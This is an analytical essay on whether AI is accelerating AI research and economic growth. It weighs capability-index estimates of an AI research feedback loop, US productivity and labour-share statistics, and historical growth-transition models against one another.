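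That doesn't mean AI is improving seven times as fast, because loss understates progress in the earlier period. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. OpenAI's models improved a great deal over that time, but mainly through later stages of training. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) also notes that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code.

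The cause of the change is also uncertain. AI systems may have begun to speed up AI research, but *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) proposes a simpler explanation. In this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and when it solved the problem, it benefited all at once from two years of ordinary human research and a large stock of unused computing power. That would be a one-off gain, and progress should slow again once OpenAI has used it up.

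Broader measures show smaller jumps. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a speed-up in three of four measures of ability, around when companies introduced models that reason step by step. The fourth, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code, shows no speed-up. In a late 2026 post in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist looks at companies separately. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, and Anthropic's in late 2025. Each company's progress was nearly linear before and after its speed-up. This pattern would appear if each company had adopted a new training method once, even if AI had not sped up AI research. It also fits Hanson's expectation that rivals catch up, since OpenAI pulled ahead after its speed-up and Anthropic overtook it after its own.

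Cunningham and colleagues tested the loop more directly, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models into one score. A model gains one point if its developers use about 15% more computing power or make their software about 15% more efficient. Over the past few years, research effort and software efficiency have both roughly tripled each year, so a 15% gain in efficiency takes about 15% more research effort. The loop therefore sustains itself if a model that is one point better makes AI researchers at least 15% more productive.

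The latest model in their comparison, Claude Opus 4.8, scores 16 points higher than a model from February 2025. In a survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them about four times as productive, which works out to a gain of 9% per point, compounded. To reach the threshold, they would have had to become almost twelve times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold estimate is probably too high. But newer models seem to raise productivity more per point, so an average over a year and a half may understate the loop's current strength.

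Davidson has since become more confident that AI will soon automate AI research. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) estimates that AI has already about doubled the pace of progress, even though computing power hasn't grown any faster. This counts against the view that extra research labour is useless without more chips. He still calls an intelligence explosion "far from inevitable", because a shortage of chips for experiments could slow research later on.

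National statistics show much less. US output per hour grew 2.4% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), revised up from 2.1% in its *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That is close to the 2.2% average since 1947. Growth in the third quarter alone was the strongest since 2020, at an annual rate of 4.9%, but single quarters are erratic. Manufacturing productivity was slightly lower than a year earlier. In a survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine out of ten of more than 5,000 executives said that AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firms in the past three years.

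Labour received 52.7% of business output in the third quarter, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. One would expect the share to fall if machines were replacing workers, but it can also fall for other reasons, such as less competition between firms. It is still far above 31%, the level below which machine researchers would make growth accelerate in the simple model.

AI may barely show up in growth statistics only because the sector is still small. AI companies' revenue has been roughly tripling each year. A sector that starts at 0.1% of output and grows at that rate adds 0.2 percentage points to growth at first, but 1.7 points two years later if its share keeps rising. Cunningham and colleagues suggest instead that AI may improve fastest at work that is easy to check, such as programming and mathematics, and much more slowly at the other work an economy needs. Progress in AI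 research could then accelerate for years without much effect on output.

### What each reading of history implies from here

If the theory of continuous acceleration is right, growth should begin to rise again, without a sharp break, once output can be used to fund researchers. An initial boost from AI could greatly speed this up. In Roodman's formula, raising growth from 3% to 10% a year cuts the time until output becomes infinite from 61 years to 18.

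Hanson's sequence of eras implies a jump to a far faster constant growth rate, with output doubling every few weeks. His economic model of machine intelligence gives a much milder result, with growth of 4.3% a year without machine intelligence and 45% with it. That is about a tenfold increase, while each of his past transitions sped up growth more than a hundredfold. The milder figure has a stronger basis because it comes from an account of how machines would replace workers, while the larger one comes from three past ratios. Either rate would be unmistakable in world output within a few years.

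Philippon's model of growth in equal steps also allows for a jump, but a smaller one. If AI is a general-purpose technology as important as electricity and the combustion engine were in 1930, TFP growth would start at about 3.3% a year, and output per hour would grow by about 4.7%. Both rates would then fall by half over about thirty years. Without a new break, the steps since 1947 imply that US output per hour would now be growing by only about 1.2% a year.

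It has in fact grown by 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Philippon's rule was closer for 2007 to 2019, when it implies growth of about 1.3% a year and the actual rate was 1.5%. The larger gap since 2019 could be an early sign of a larger step. But it began three years before chatbots came into wide use, the period includes the pandemic, and the data fit steady exponential growth at the long-run rate of 2.2% just as well. A few more years at 2.3% would count against Philippon's rule unless there has been a break, while a return to about 1.2% would support it.

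If the economy has escaped stagnation only once, the past gives no reason to expect another acceleration, and growth should slow as the number of human researchers levels off. AI could still change this, but the argument that it will would have to rest on evidence about AI.

### How far the comparison holds

Estimates of the chance of another transition depend on whether time is measured in years or in doublings of the world economy. Farming began about 12,000 years ago, so there has been an average of one transition every 6,000 years. At that rate, the chance of another in the next 23 years is 0.4%. But the world economy has doubled about 16 times since farming began, and at its present growth rate it would double again in 23 years. Two transitions in 16 doublings give a chance of about 12% over the same period. Counting doublings makes more sense if economic activity drives change, since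 far more of it happens in a year now than in a Neolithic century. Even so, two transitions are too few for a precise estimate and are compatible with anything from about 2% to 36%.

The earlier transitions also took centuries or longer to show in world totals, because they began among a small part of humanity. If AI followed the same pattern, people alive today might never see its effects in the statistics. There are good reasons to expect those effects sooner, since each new farmer or engineer took about twenty years to raise and train, while a company can copy a trained AI model onto as many chips as it has. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months, which is faster than any human population could grow.

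Software is easy to copy, but the chips and power stations it needs take time and money to build. If spending on them tripled every year from 1% of world output, it would exceed world output in a little over four years. The present pace therefore has to slow soon unless AI makes the economy grow much faster. Firms also have to reorganise their work before they can benefit from a new technology, as they had to with electricity.

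People may also decide to slow AI down, much as families' choices to have fewer children ended the last acceleration. Local protests already led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to Cunningham and colleagues. But birth rates fell in almost every country without any agreement between them, whereas a country that restricts AI has to consider whether others will go ahead, since software developed in one place can soon be in use everywhere else.
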